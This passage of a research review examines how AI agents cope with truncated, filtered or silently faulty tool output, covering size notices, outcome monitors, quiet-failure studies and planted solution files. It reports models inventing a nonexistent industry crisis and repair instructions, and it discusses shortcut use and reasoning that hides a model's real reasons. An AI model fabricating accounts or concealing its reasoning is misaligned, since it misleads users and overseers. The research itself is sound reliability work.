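| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hides an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A used-up quota became "502: Bad Gateway" |
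| The system turns bad input into a plausible falsehood | 4 | Error messages became a report on an industry crisis |
| Someone misses a step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | Blocked tools produced the entry "normal/empty" |

The explanation behind the "502" message was lost in stages. A daily digest failed two days in a row because other jobs had used up a free quota with the model's provider. The provider's reply included this explanation, but one program wrapped the reply in a general error, the next never read the body of that error, and a third kept only the code and its standard label. The owner learned that something had failed but not what to do about it.

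In the 60-day incident, a backup could not write to an external disk because macOS was denying scheduled jobs access. macOS also blocked the tools meant to diagnose the problem, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as "normal/empty". Wu changed the tools to save error messages separately and to mark a blocked check as blocked.

About 70% of the failures came to light because a person noticed that the assistant's output was odd or missing. Wu included only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so the figure can't measure how well those checks worked overall. Wu also runs the system and classified the incidents with Claude's help, without an independent reviewer.

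Some of the incidents are evidence against giving the model everything. In one, a logging mistake put error messages where research notes should have been, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened (Hugging Face hosts AI models). In another, a system alert stayed in the chat history, and when the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented repair instructions. After both incidents, Wu kept such text out of the model's context. Someone still needed to see the errors, but mixing them with ordinary data did not help the model recognise them.

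### When the agent can look again

People who favour cutting reply that an agent can often recover a lost line by running the command again, opening the full file or trying another search. According to Weinberger and Hozez, the loss then leads to extra steps instead of a failed task. Their main campaign is consistent with this, since costs rose and success did not fall.

Agents sometimes make unnecessary calls to retrieve data that was left out. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents*, a guide for developers who work with road-traffic data, recommends returning a small sample of a large result along with the total number of rows. It also recommends explaining in the prompt that the sample is deliberate, because otherwise the model may waste calls trying to fetch the rest. With the row count, an agent that has 20 rows out of several thousand can tell that it doesn't have them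 all.

Recovery depends on that kind of clue. In the log example, an agent with the first 200 lines can see that the ending is missing, but an agent with the last 200 lines sees "completed" and has no particular reason to go back. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when command-line coding agents fail, the trouble typically starts within the first few steps and often stays hidden until the agent can no longer recover. They attribute most failures to epistemic errors (roughly, false or unsupported beliefs), which need not come from missing output. But an agent that wrongly believes the load worked might delete the source file, and rereading the log after that would be too late.

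Whether cutting is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the agent suspects a loss. Let *q* be the chance that a cut removes a line that matters, *s* the chance that the agent suspects this and recovers the line, *c* the cost of recovering it, and *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches. The expected cost of cutting is

*q* × (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*L*)

Suppose that one cut in 500 removes a line that matters, the agent recovers half of those lines, and each recovery costs five cents. Cutting the job log saves 39 cents, so it pays only if an uncaught error costs less than about $390. If the agent recovered nine lines in ten, the limit would rise to nearly $2,000. For an installer's progress messages, *q* is close to zero, so cutting is almost always worth it. Missing 3,112 rows from a log of customer orders could easily cost more than either limit.

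The calculation assumes that an agent with the full log would have caught the error. If it would have overlooked line 340 anyway, cutting the log did no additional harm.

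## The case for marking what was cut and attaching warnings

People who favour marking cuts do not want to rely on the agent suspecting that text is missing. They argue that a harness can shorten tool output safely if it marks what it cut, keeps the removed text retrievable and attaches warnings.

In the job-log example, a harness that passed on the last 200 lines could add a note that it had removed 1,000 others and stored the whole log under an identifier. The agent would then have a reason to doubt "completed" and could search the stored log for "skipped", though it would still have to think of the right word to search for. Even if the agent spent five cents on a search after every cut, filtering would still save 34 of the original 39 cents.

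### Size notices, saved output and paging

ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management*, the documentation for a library that connects tools to language models, describes a typical format. When the library cuts a result from 20,000 characters to 2,000, it adds a header with both sizes and an identifier for the full text, and it marks the gap with the number of characters missing. The agent can then read the stored text a page at a time, 8,000 characters by default. If the result is JSON, the library tries to remove whole items and add a count of those removed, so that the rest stays readable.

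Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits* describes a similar feature that saves any result of 10,000 characters or more. The model gets a preview, a one-line sketch of the data's structure and a handle for fetching the rest. It can also search the saved result for a phrase. By default, paging doesn't work for structured data, because the feature stores it as one long line and the reading tool pages by line. The second page is therefore empty unless developers choose a different layout.

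The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports how many lines and characters it saved and adds a recovery hint suited to what the agent can do. For example, an agent that can't open files has no use for a file's location.

Most of these notices give the amount of missing text but not its content. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) includes a more informative example, in which a model shortened a test report to its only failing test and replaced the rest with "individual test lines omitted; mostly PASSED". An agent can use this to judge whether to fetch the missing lines, if the model read them correctly. "Mostly PASSED" would still be accurate if the model had overlooked a second failure.

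The alarm standards have safeguards for suppressed alarms that correspond roughly to these features:

| Safeguard for a suppressed alarm | Nearest equivalent for tool output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm stays in the log | Saved full output with an identifier | ToolRegistry saves nothing unless a developer turns storage on |
| Anyone can open a list of shelved alarms | A notice with the size of the cut | The list names each alarm, but most notices give only a count |
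| The operator gives a reason | A description of the missing text | Few notices have one |
| A time limit brings the alarm back | An expiry time for the saved text | Expiry deletes the text |
| Critical alarms need special authorisation | No cutting of error messages | This protects only loud failures |

A shelved alarm returns when its time limit expires, even if the operator has forgotten it, whereas ToolRegistry deletes a stored result after 24 hours, or earlier if the store fills up. Pydantic's version keeps results indefinitely by default. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting saved output also breaks every reference to it in older transcripts. With storage off, ToolRegistry still reports how much it cut, but the agent can't recover the text, which amounts to filtering as the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate uses the term.

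Saving the output doesn't necessarily make it available to the agent either. In Google's design for road-traffic data, the application retrieves all the rows from storage and shows them to the user, while the model writes its summary from the sample. The agent would therefore miss an odd value in row 3,000, even though the user receives that row.

Many frameworks lack even these features. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven frameworks and found two general-purpose cutters, both of which cut text by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks did not cut tool output at all. The only cutter they found that removes whole lines and reports doing so was an add-on for shell commands.

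### Whether agents act on the notices

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reviewed the case for saving output to files and found two practitioner accounts and no strong studies. It warned that an agent may never open the file, may search it for the wrong term, or may load an excerpt that leaves out the decisive line.

Kumar's 600 runs of coding agents contain 518 truncation notices. Of these, 468 included advice, such as narrowing the search, and the agent's next step was a narrower query after 76.9% of them, compared with 44.0% of the 50 notices without advice. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but nobody assigned the notices at random, so the two kinds may have followed different commands. The records also don't show whether the agents found what they needed.

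Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, looked at logs from a program that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. Long responses came in chunks, and no agent ever requested a second one. The paper's title is broader than this evidence, which comes from only one program. Petrova and her colleagues also counted only explicit requests for the next chunk, so their count would not include agents that ran a narrower search instead, as most of Kumar's did. A narrower search is often the better choice.

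*WorkBench*, a set of simulated office tasks, has a search tool that returns at most five results. The tool's description states this limit, but *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that when five calendar events came back, the model assumed there were no others. Stating the limit only in the description is a weak form of notice, because five results could also mean that exactly five events exist. A line in the result, such as "5 of 23 shown", would remove the ambiguity.

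*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* tested retrieval more directly. It compared two versions of a harness that masked old tool outputs, only one of which let the agent retrieve the originals. Across 32 comparisons, the version with retrieval did better in 15, worse in 14 and the same in three. Its average success rate was 0.36 percentage points lower. Agents rarely used retrieval. In over half of the settings that offered it, no agent used it, and use was concentrated in the smallest model with the smallest context window.

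This is fairly strong evidence that retrieval adds little for old output, which the agent has already had a chance to use, but weaker evidence about output that a harness cuts before the agent sees it. Sehgal and colleagues also built a tool for requesting further pages, but every result fitted on the first page, so they could not test whether agents would use it.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) tested notices telling a coding agent that its history had been shortened. Woolford and Suzuki reran one session, in which the agent had settled on a plan just before compaction, 35 times with each of several compaction methods. Their own method listed the kinds of content it had removed, reminded the agent that its earlier claims might need checking, and offered a recovery tool. Agents kept to the plan about twice as often with this method as with either alternative. Without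 the guidance, they kept to it somewhat less often, but the difference was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit probably came from the text the method preserved. The test covered only one session and mostly used one small model.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) compared a 100,000-byte limit on tool output with a 30,000-byte one, but its logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so no one could tell whether the lower limit had ever cut anything. A harness that records each cut for its developers would avoid this problem, regardless of what it shows the agent.

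### Pointing the agent to the right file

An agent that knows where the full output is may still base its answer on something else. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Each simulation produces a report that can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. Some agents received up to 100,000 characters of the report in the prompt, while others received an index of its sections and had to open the ones they wanted.

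GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs with the index, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT agents usually read a second file instead, which they had asked the simulator to write with the same values to more digits. In one case, the report listed a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option. The second file listed 2.75065, and GPT-5.1 dropped the last two digits instead of rounding, so it chose 2.750.

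To test whether the index caused the errors, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued the same run twice, once with the report in the prompt and once with the index. The model answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the index.

Telling the agent to round properly didn't help, but telling it to answer from the report, because the report held the authoritative values, nearly eliminated the skipping. The second instruction also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 81.6%, about eight points higher than with either the index alone or the report in the prompt, so a saved file with the right directions can work better than showing the agent the full text.

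However, the instruction also explained the exact trap, that unrounded values might match a neighbouring option, so whoever wrote it had to know about the problem already. Putting every report that fitted into the prompt, and using the index only for the rest, also removed nearly all the skipping, without requiring that knowledge. This is one reason to leave output whole when there is room.

### How Outcome Monitors detects a suspicious result

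Notices cover only text the harness knows it removed, so a result that was already wrong when it arrived needs a different check. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that compares each tool result with patterns from earlier, fault-free runs and attaches a warning if the result breaks one.

They extracted the patterns from 400 fault-free workflows in ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests how agents cope with faulty tools. They divided the workflows into five groups and checked each group against patterns from the other four, so no workflow supplied the patterns used to check it. The program accepts a pattern only if it holds in every example, and most types also need a minimum number of examples:

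| Pattern | Requirement | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and types | Seen in the fault-free results | A temperature arrives as text |
| Repeated request | A field matches what the agent asked for in at least two calls | The flight number differs from the one requested |
| Positive number | Above zero in at least three results | A negative price |
| Known values | At least four results with no more than eight different values | An unfamiliar currency |
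| Linear relation | One field predicts another exactly in at least four results, with three or more distinct values | A subtotal that doesn't fit the number of items |
| Date order | Two dates in the same order in at least two results | An end date before the start date |

This produced 15,041 patterns in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

The agent always receives the original result. If the result breaks a pattern, it comes with a warning that identifies the pattern, typically with the expected and observed values, and lists tools the agent could use to recover. For example, when a temperature field contained text instead of a whole number, the listed options were to call the same weather tool again or try one from another service. The agent can ignore the warning, since the program never blocks an action or makes a repair.

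The list of recovery tools comes from ToolMaze's public data on which tools can replace which. This was new information for the agents because none of the 270 tool descriptions names a substitute.

### Results with and without warnings

Panthi and Abdelfattah chose 80 difficult workflows and planted a quiet failure in each. Every model attempted each workflow with and without the monitor.

| Model | Completed without warnings | Completed with warnings |
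|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| All four | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |

The gain of 17.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 23.4. The warnings turned 62 failures into successes and seven successes into failures. This is a large improvement, but agents with warnings still failed 230 of the 320 attempts. In a separate test, a fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from five completions to 20.

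The warnings helped even though the standard prompt already asked agents to consider whether each result made sense, and they still helped when the DeepSeek models had room to reason at length. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried having a second model review each tool call before it ran. The reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points and added $9.24 to the bill, compared with 15 points and $0.13 for the warnings. They had adapted the reviewer from another team's design, so the original might do better.

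The benefit of warnings varied with the fault. In a simulated shop, when an order had an impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed six of 50 tasks without warnings and 20 with them. When payment totals didn't add up, it completed 35 of 50 either way, because warnings helped it complete nine more tasks but made it fail nine others. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the agent completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without warnings. Warnings seem to help mainly when the fault would otherwise stop the task. When the agent would have succeeded anyway, they have little to add and may distract it.

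### What the agents needed from a warning

Panthi and Abdelfattah then varied the warning's content and timing in tests on 57 new workflows with the two DeepSeek models. These tests used a generic caution that the result might be unreliable.

| Test | What the agent received | Completed, of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No warning | 29 |
| 1 | Caution on every result, no recovery tools | 30 |
| 1 | Caution on every result, with recovery tools | 43 |
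| 2 | No warning | 26 |
| 2 | Caution with recovery tools on suspicious results | 33 |
| 2 | The same, but attached to the next normal result | 32 |
| 2 | Caution with recovery tools on every result | 46 |

In the first test, removing the list of recovery tools eliminated the whole gain. In another comparison, where both warnings included the list, agents completed 43 of 114 workflows with the generic caution and 40 with the full diagnosis. Diagnostic detail made no detectable difference, although a test of this size would probably miss an effect smaller than about 18 percentage points.

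A caution that gave the agent nothing to do was about as useful as no caution, which fits the alarm standards' rule that every alarm needs a response. The comparison is loose, because a team works out the specific response to an alarm in advance, whereas 91.5% of warnings in the main experiment gave the agent at least two options. Agents then switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time and retried the same tool 14.0% of the time.

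The second test casts doubt on whether the monitor is needed. Agents completed the most workflows when every result carried a caution and a list, even when nothing was wrong. Perhaps the list helped mainly by showing agents which tools were interchangeable. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not test the list without a caution, so their results don't show whether this explanation is right. If it is, a developer could put that information in the tool descriptions and do without a detector. The detector did reduce the number of warnings from about 600 per model to between 80 and 91, which matters if warnings are expensive or distracting.

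One result suggests otherwise. A simpler detector that checked only the format of results raised completion from 13 to 21 out of 80, compared with 25 for the full monitor. Only 12% of the simpler detector's warnings offered more than one recovery option, so a choice of substitutes can hardly explain the gain. However, the gain narrowly missed statistical significance.

Explanations may be more useful when the agent already knows how to recover. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) studied what agents did after a write request timed out. When the write had not gone through, agents recovered correctly in 39 of 576 runs with the original instructions and in all 576 with clearer ones. Recovery steps alone worked in all 288 runs, but defining the intended effect without giving any steps worked in 276 of 288. A timeout is an obvious failure, so these agents did not have to discover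 that something was wrong.

### How many warnings would be true

In Panthi and Abdelfattah's audit, the monitor caught 79.6% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of sound results. An earlier version that checked only the format caught 55% and wrongly flagged 18%. The base-rate formula then gives these shares of true warnings:

| Share of results with a fault | True warnings, full monitor | True warnings, earlier version |
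|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 37% | 3% |
| 10% | 86% | 25% |

If 1% of 10,000 results were faulty, the full monitor would flag about 80 of the 100 faulty results and 138 of the 9,900 sound ones. The earlier version would flag 55 faulty results and 1,782 sound ones, so an agent would be right to ignore nearly all of its warnings. Most of the difference comes from the false-alarm rate. For at least half of the warnings to be true, at least 1.7% of results would have to be faulty with the full monitor, and about 25% with the earlier version.

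Faults in real use are probably nearer 1% than 10%. Panthi and Abdelfattah applied the same method to recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of the responses it checked. Even if every flag were correct and the detector still caught 79.6% of faults, only about 1% of the responses would have been faulty. Faults that the detector can't recognise would add to that. Because the detector flagged so few responses, its false-alarm rate on them must have been below 1.39%, which would make a warning more trustworthy than the table suggests.

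With a false-alarm rate of 1.39% per result, an agent that makes 100 fault-free calls has about a 75% chance of receiving at least one false warning, if the errors are independent. Panthi and Abdelfattah's fault-free runs were shorter, and 14 of 114 contained a false warning. Agents completed 74 of the 114 runs with the monitor and the same number without it, though five runs succeeded only with the monitor and five others only without it.

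They also calculated when the monitor would be worth using. On their central estimates it never does net harm, however rare faults are. On the most pessimistic reading, it adds 11.25 points when there is a fault and costs 5.26 points when there isn't. If *p* is the share of runs with a fault, the monitor then breaks even when

11.25*p* = 5.26(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.32

About a third of runs would need to contain a fault, which few developers would tolerate for long.

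### Faults that the patterns miss

Panthi and Abdelfattah planted the faults in all of these completion tests. Some were easy to express as patterns, such as an unknown order status. For a harder test, they used eight types of fault drawn from incidents that Wu recorded in a working assistant. Whoever wrote the faults had not seen the patterns.

Detection fell to about 46%, and at that rate, with faults in 1% of results, only a quarter of warnings would point to a real fault. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that changed a structured value, such as a number or a category, but only six of 27 that altered ordinary-looking text. Warnings did not change how many tasks agents completed, partly because agents finished about two-thirds of them without warnings. But in roughly one in five of the runs without warnings where the bad value could be traced, it spread to a later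 step or the final answer, and most of those runs still passed.

The monitor caught none of the eight faults that truncated a result, with either model. A shortened list can have all the right fields and types, so it breaks no pattern. This makes size notices more important, because a harness that cuts a result can report the cut without having to detect it. But if the tool or the database makes the cut, as in many of the cases that Singh and colleagues found, the harness may have no record of it.

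*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that an explicit error flag stops agents from inventing answers when an API fails. The paper adds that a search tool can't raise such a flag reliably, because it can't detect whether the document the agent needs is missing from its results.

A monitor that learns patterns from normal results can also treat a permanent loss as normal. If it were trained on output from the BV-BRC genome wrapper, for example, it would never flag the missing quality scores. Wu found a similar problem with hand-written checks. In a review of 15 incidents, the checks had prevented none of them the first time, but after Wu updated the checks, they blocked 87% from happening again.

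## Do agents notice the anomalies they are shown?

If a monitor classifies a loss as normal, only the agent can catch it. The same is true if a harness passes on the whole output without comment. The argument for cutting output also depends on the agent's attention, because its supporters expect agents to notice more in a shorter text. The case for each of these three approaches therefore depends partly on how often agents notice something wrong in the text they receive.

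### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured this by breaking tools on purpose. Agents worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a share-trading account. In four-fifths of the runs, Kraishan planned one of these faults:

- The tool timed out.
- The tool disappeared, and a message told the agent that it was unavailable.
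- The tool rejected the call because of an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- The tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

Only the wrong value is a quiet failure, because the other faults come with an error message. Each fault happened once, and later calls worked normally. Kraishan ran six models 1,920 times in total and excluded 226 runs in which the planned fault never occurred.

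Kraishan then used a language model to judge whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model received the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. Its judgments matched a human reader's on 85.9% of 92 runs. Kraishan also checked whether the simulated system ended in the same state as in a separate fault-free run by the same model as the agent.

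| What happened | Agent treated the result as a problem | System ended in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated 91.3% of all loud failures as problems, against 58.8% of quiet ones. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs where the call had succeeded, so they would have made some of their reports about wrong values anyway. Suppose that agents really noticed a share *d* of the wrong values, and reported a problem in 26.8% of the remaining cases regardless. Then

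0.588 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268, so *d* ≈ 0.44

The same correction gives 88% for loud failures. The figure for quiet failures is rough because results varied a lot between the 24 tasks. Even before the correction, its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to spot. A fuel reading larger than the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high looks like any other price to an agent that hasn't seen the right one. A list with an item missing may look complete, and a filter can produce such a list. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, covers similar errors, including out-of-date information and an item that closely resembles the right one. An agent would need a second source to catch some of these errors, however carefully it read the first.

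Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay less attention to the content. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that an agent whose call times out has no value to carry forward and can hardly continue as if the call had succeeded. Singh and colleagues point out that a partial result stays available for later reasoning, whereas an explicit error does not.

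The system reached the usual state about equally often whether the agent noticed the fault (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%), but this comparison mixes easy faults with hard ones. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed it. That association weakened and was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also controlled for differences between models.

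The end state is also a poor measure of the harm a wrong value causes. If an agent reads a false account balance and reports it to the user, the user is misinformed even though the account is in the correct state.

These rates limit what whole output can achieve. Let *v* be the chance that a line showing an error survives filtering, *n* the chance that the agent notices it in the filtered text, and *m* the chance that it notices it in the full text. Filtering then catches more errors if

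*v* × *n* > *m*

If *m* is 0.44, a filter that keeps 90% of such lines has to raise the noticing rate for the lines it keeps above 0.49 before the agent notices more of them overall. A filter that keeps only half would have to raise that rate above 0.88, which is about the corrected rate for loud failures. Kraishan did not vary the length of the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering raises the noticing rate at all.

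### Solutions left in plain sight

An agent may also overlook information that would help it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to the agents' tasks where the agents were likely to come across them. On Terminal-Bench and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

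A solution counted as seen if its name or description reached the agent's context, and as used if the agent issued any command that referred to it, even just to open the file. The ranges below cover three models, one fine-tuned for this kind of work.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
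| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The most extreme case was in AppWorld, where OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was shown the solution command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%. A more obvious file name didn't increase use on SWE-Bench, where the same model used `SOLUTION.sh` in 8.4% of runs and `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7.0%.

Here, "seen" means only that the text was in the agent's context. The agent may not have noticed it, just as the operators at Milford Haven did not notice the flare-drum alarm they were shown.

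When Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a file editor in addition to the command line, it completed more SWE-Bench tasks but used the planted solution less often, in 11.3% of runs instead of 17.4%. They suspect that a dedicated editor prompts the agent to start editing, as it learned to do in training, without exploring the code first.

### A failure to notice, or a choice?

An agent could have good reasons not to use a solution file. The file might be a trap or a leftover from someone else's attempt, or using it might count as cheating. To check for such reasons, Engländer and colleagues took the runs in which an agent saw the solution and didn't use it, and had a language model read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting.

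| What the agent did | gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0% | 78.3% | 75.7% |
| Mentioned it and moved on | 44.6% | 21.0% | 19.5% |
| Called it suspicious | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Planned to use it but didn't | 0.6% | 0% | 3.1% |

On SWE-Bench, both models passed over the file without a mention in more than 96% of these runs.

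According to the paper, the agents proceed as if they had never made the observation. That fits SWE-Bench well, but on Terminal-Bench gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of the runs. In one AppWorld run, it listed the available apps, including "solution", Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, and then looked at the phone app. In Endsley's terms, the agent had perceived the word (level one) without understanding what it meant for the task (level two).

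But an agent's written reasoning may leave out its real reasons. Kraishan cites earlier research in which reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced them. A model trained to avoid shortcuts might skip a solution file without comment, and the judge would record that it never mentioned the file.

Two other facts make it less likely that agents deliberately ignored `solution.sh`. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt in these experiments already told agents to investigate every file they found, so an agent that chose to skip the file would have been disobeying an instruction. Engländer and colleagues also interrupted gpt-oss-120b just after it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Its use of the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%, although the message didn't name the file or give permission to use it.

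When the prompt told the agent to find and run the file, use of the solution reached 95%. The agent could therefore use the solution, but this result is weaker evidence of why it normally didn't, because a direct order would also overcome any reluctance to cheat.

The agents mostly seem to have failed to see that the solution was relevant. Engländer and colleagues suggest that this is because models are trained on examples in which tool results always fit the plan. They tried three ways of training a model to use solutions it came across, and none worked.

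The low rates of use don't measure how often agents notice errors. An agent can ignore a planted solution and still do the task properly, as GLM-4.7 did in about 62% of AppWorld runs, but it can't do the task properly if it ignores an error in its data.

### Telling agents to check

If agents overlook anomalies because nothing prompts them to look, an instruction to check might help. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with answers from a broken calculator that changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the correct result. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Most did better when the prompt briefly warned that the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 81%.

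Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's answer. Without a disclaimer or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of answers correctly, although it had solved only 23% of the problems when given the broken calculator's output. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would have scored 50%. Models spotted errors more often when more of the characters had changed, and the numerical size of the error mattered less. Agents may therefore miss a single wrong digit in tool output, even when it matters a great deal.

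Warnings had a cost too. The two smaller models became much more likely to reject correct answers.

Kraishan's agents had a harder job because they had to notice the fault during a task. Kraishan gave one pair of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, an added instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. The agents noticed 59.6% of quiet failures with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Each version of the prompt had at most 96 runs with a quiet failure, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

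Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from a different prompt in *When Tools Fail*. They built ToolMaze, the benchmark that Panthi and Abdelfattah later used to test attached warnings. An agent attempts each of its 400 tasks once with working tools and once with each of four types of fault. A fault is either loud or quiet, and either permanent or gone after one call.

The failure-aware prompt in ToolMaze tells agents that tools may return unexpected data. It lists what to check (whether fields are missing, values are unreasonable or types are wrong), mentions that other combinations of tools may work, and tells the agent to stop and explain if nothing does. For faults that went away after one call, it changed the share of completed tasks as follows:

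| Model | Loud fault, standard prompt | Loud fault, failure-aware prompt | Quiet fault, standard prompt | Quiet fault, failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.75% | 65.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.00% | 75.50% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.50% | 44.25% | 9.50% | 9.25% |

Gemini gained 36.5 points on quiet faults and only 5.5 on loud ones, so the prompt probably helped it notice that something was wrong. Sonnet gained more on loud faults, which already came with an error message, so its improvement may have come mainly from knowing what to do next. MiniMax gained nothing on quiet faults.

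Several differences could explain why this prompt worked and Kraishan's didn't. This prompt was more specific and told agents how to respond. Some of ToolMaze's quiet faults were also obvious, such as physically impossible values or answers unrelated to the request, whereas a number that has shifted by 20% can look normal. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Even with the failure-aware prompt, agents recovered from quiet faults much less often than from loud ones. Zhu and colleagues counted an agent as recovered if it successfully retried the call, found another route, or stopped when the task had become impossible. Averaged over nine models, agents recovered from about 81% of temporary loud faults and 28% of temporary quiet ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for loud and 18% for quiet.

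A general instruction may also fail because it comes too early. The message that raised gpt-oss-120b's use of planted solutions came just after the agent had seen the file. A warning attached to a result is also well timed, but a person or program must first identify which results need one.

### Whether more reasoning helps

The experiments appear to give conflicting results on the effect of reasoning. Engländer and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions on Terminal-Bench in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. This was partly because it saw the solution more often at the higher settings, but even among the runs in which it saw the solution, use rose from 17.7% to 36.7% and then 45.7%. On SWE-Bench, use rose from 0.8% at the low setting to 17.4% at the high one. In AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

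Kraishan compared three reasoning models with standard models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed fewer faults, loud and quiet ones combined:

| Family | Noticed the fault, reasoning model | Noticed the fault, standard model | Changed the next action, reasoning model | Changed the next action, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.0% | 88.2% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
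| DeepSeek | 78.6% | 82.5% | 74.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen | 67.5% | 84.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |

Across the three families, reasoning models noticed 9.3 points less and changed their next action 10.4 points more. They recovered about equally often.

Part of the conflict may come from how Kraishan measured noticing. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model might work out privately that a value is wrong and then act without comment, which would make it appear to notice less and act more. The figures for changed actions can't confirm this, because an agent that suspects nothing and moves on to the next step after a wrong value has also changed its action.

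The comparisons also differ in what they varied. Engländer and colleagues changed a setting on one model, while DeepSeek's two models, R1 and V3, also differ in training. R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The Claude pair is closer to a test of reasoning alone, but the difference in how often the two models noticed anomalies was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan analysed all their fault runs instead of only the matched ones. Most of the evidence that reasoning models notice less comes from Qwen.

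gpt-oss-120b at low effort is a weak starting point, too. It solved only 3.2% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, compared with 40.5% at high effort. An agent that becomes so much better at everything will probably make better use of a planted solution as well. Kraishan's reasoning models had a budget of 2,048 tokens for thinking, which might not have been enough to show a benefit.

The prompts may have encouraged opposite behavior. Kraishan told agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, while Engländer and colleagues told agents in their Terminal-Bench prompt to investigate every file. If reasoning makes a model better at following instructions, it could lead Kraishan's agents to continue despite a fault and the Terminal-Bench agents to open a solution file.

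My best guess is that reasoning helps an agent use text once it seems relevant but doesn't reliably make the agent question a plausible value. Neither experiment tests this directly.

Testing a single model on Kraishan's faults at several effort settings, and letting the judge read the model's private reasoning, would settle much of the disagreement.

### How far the results apply to stronger models

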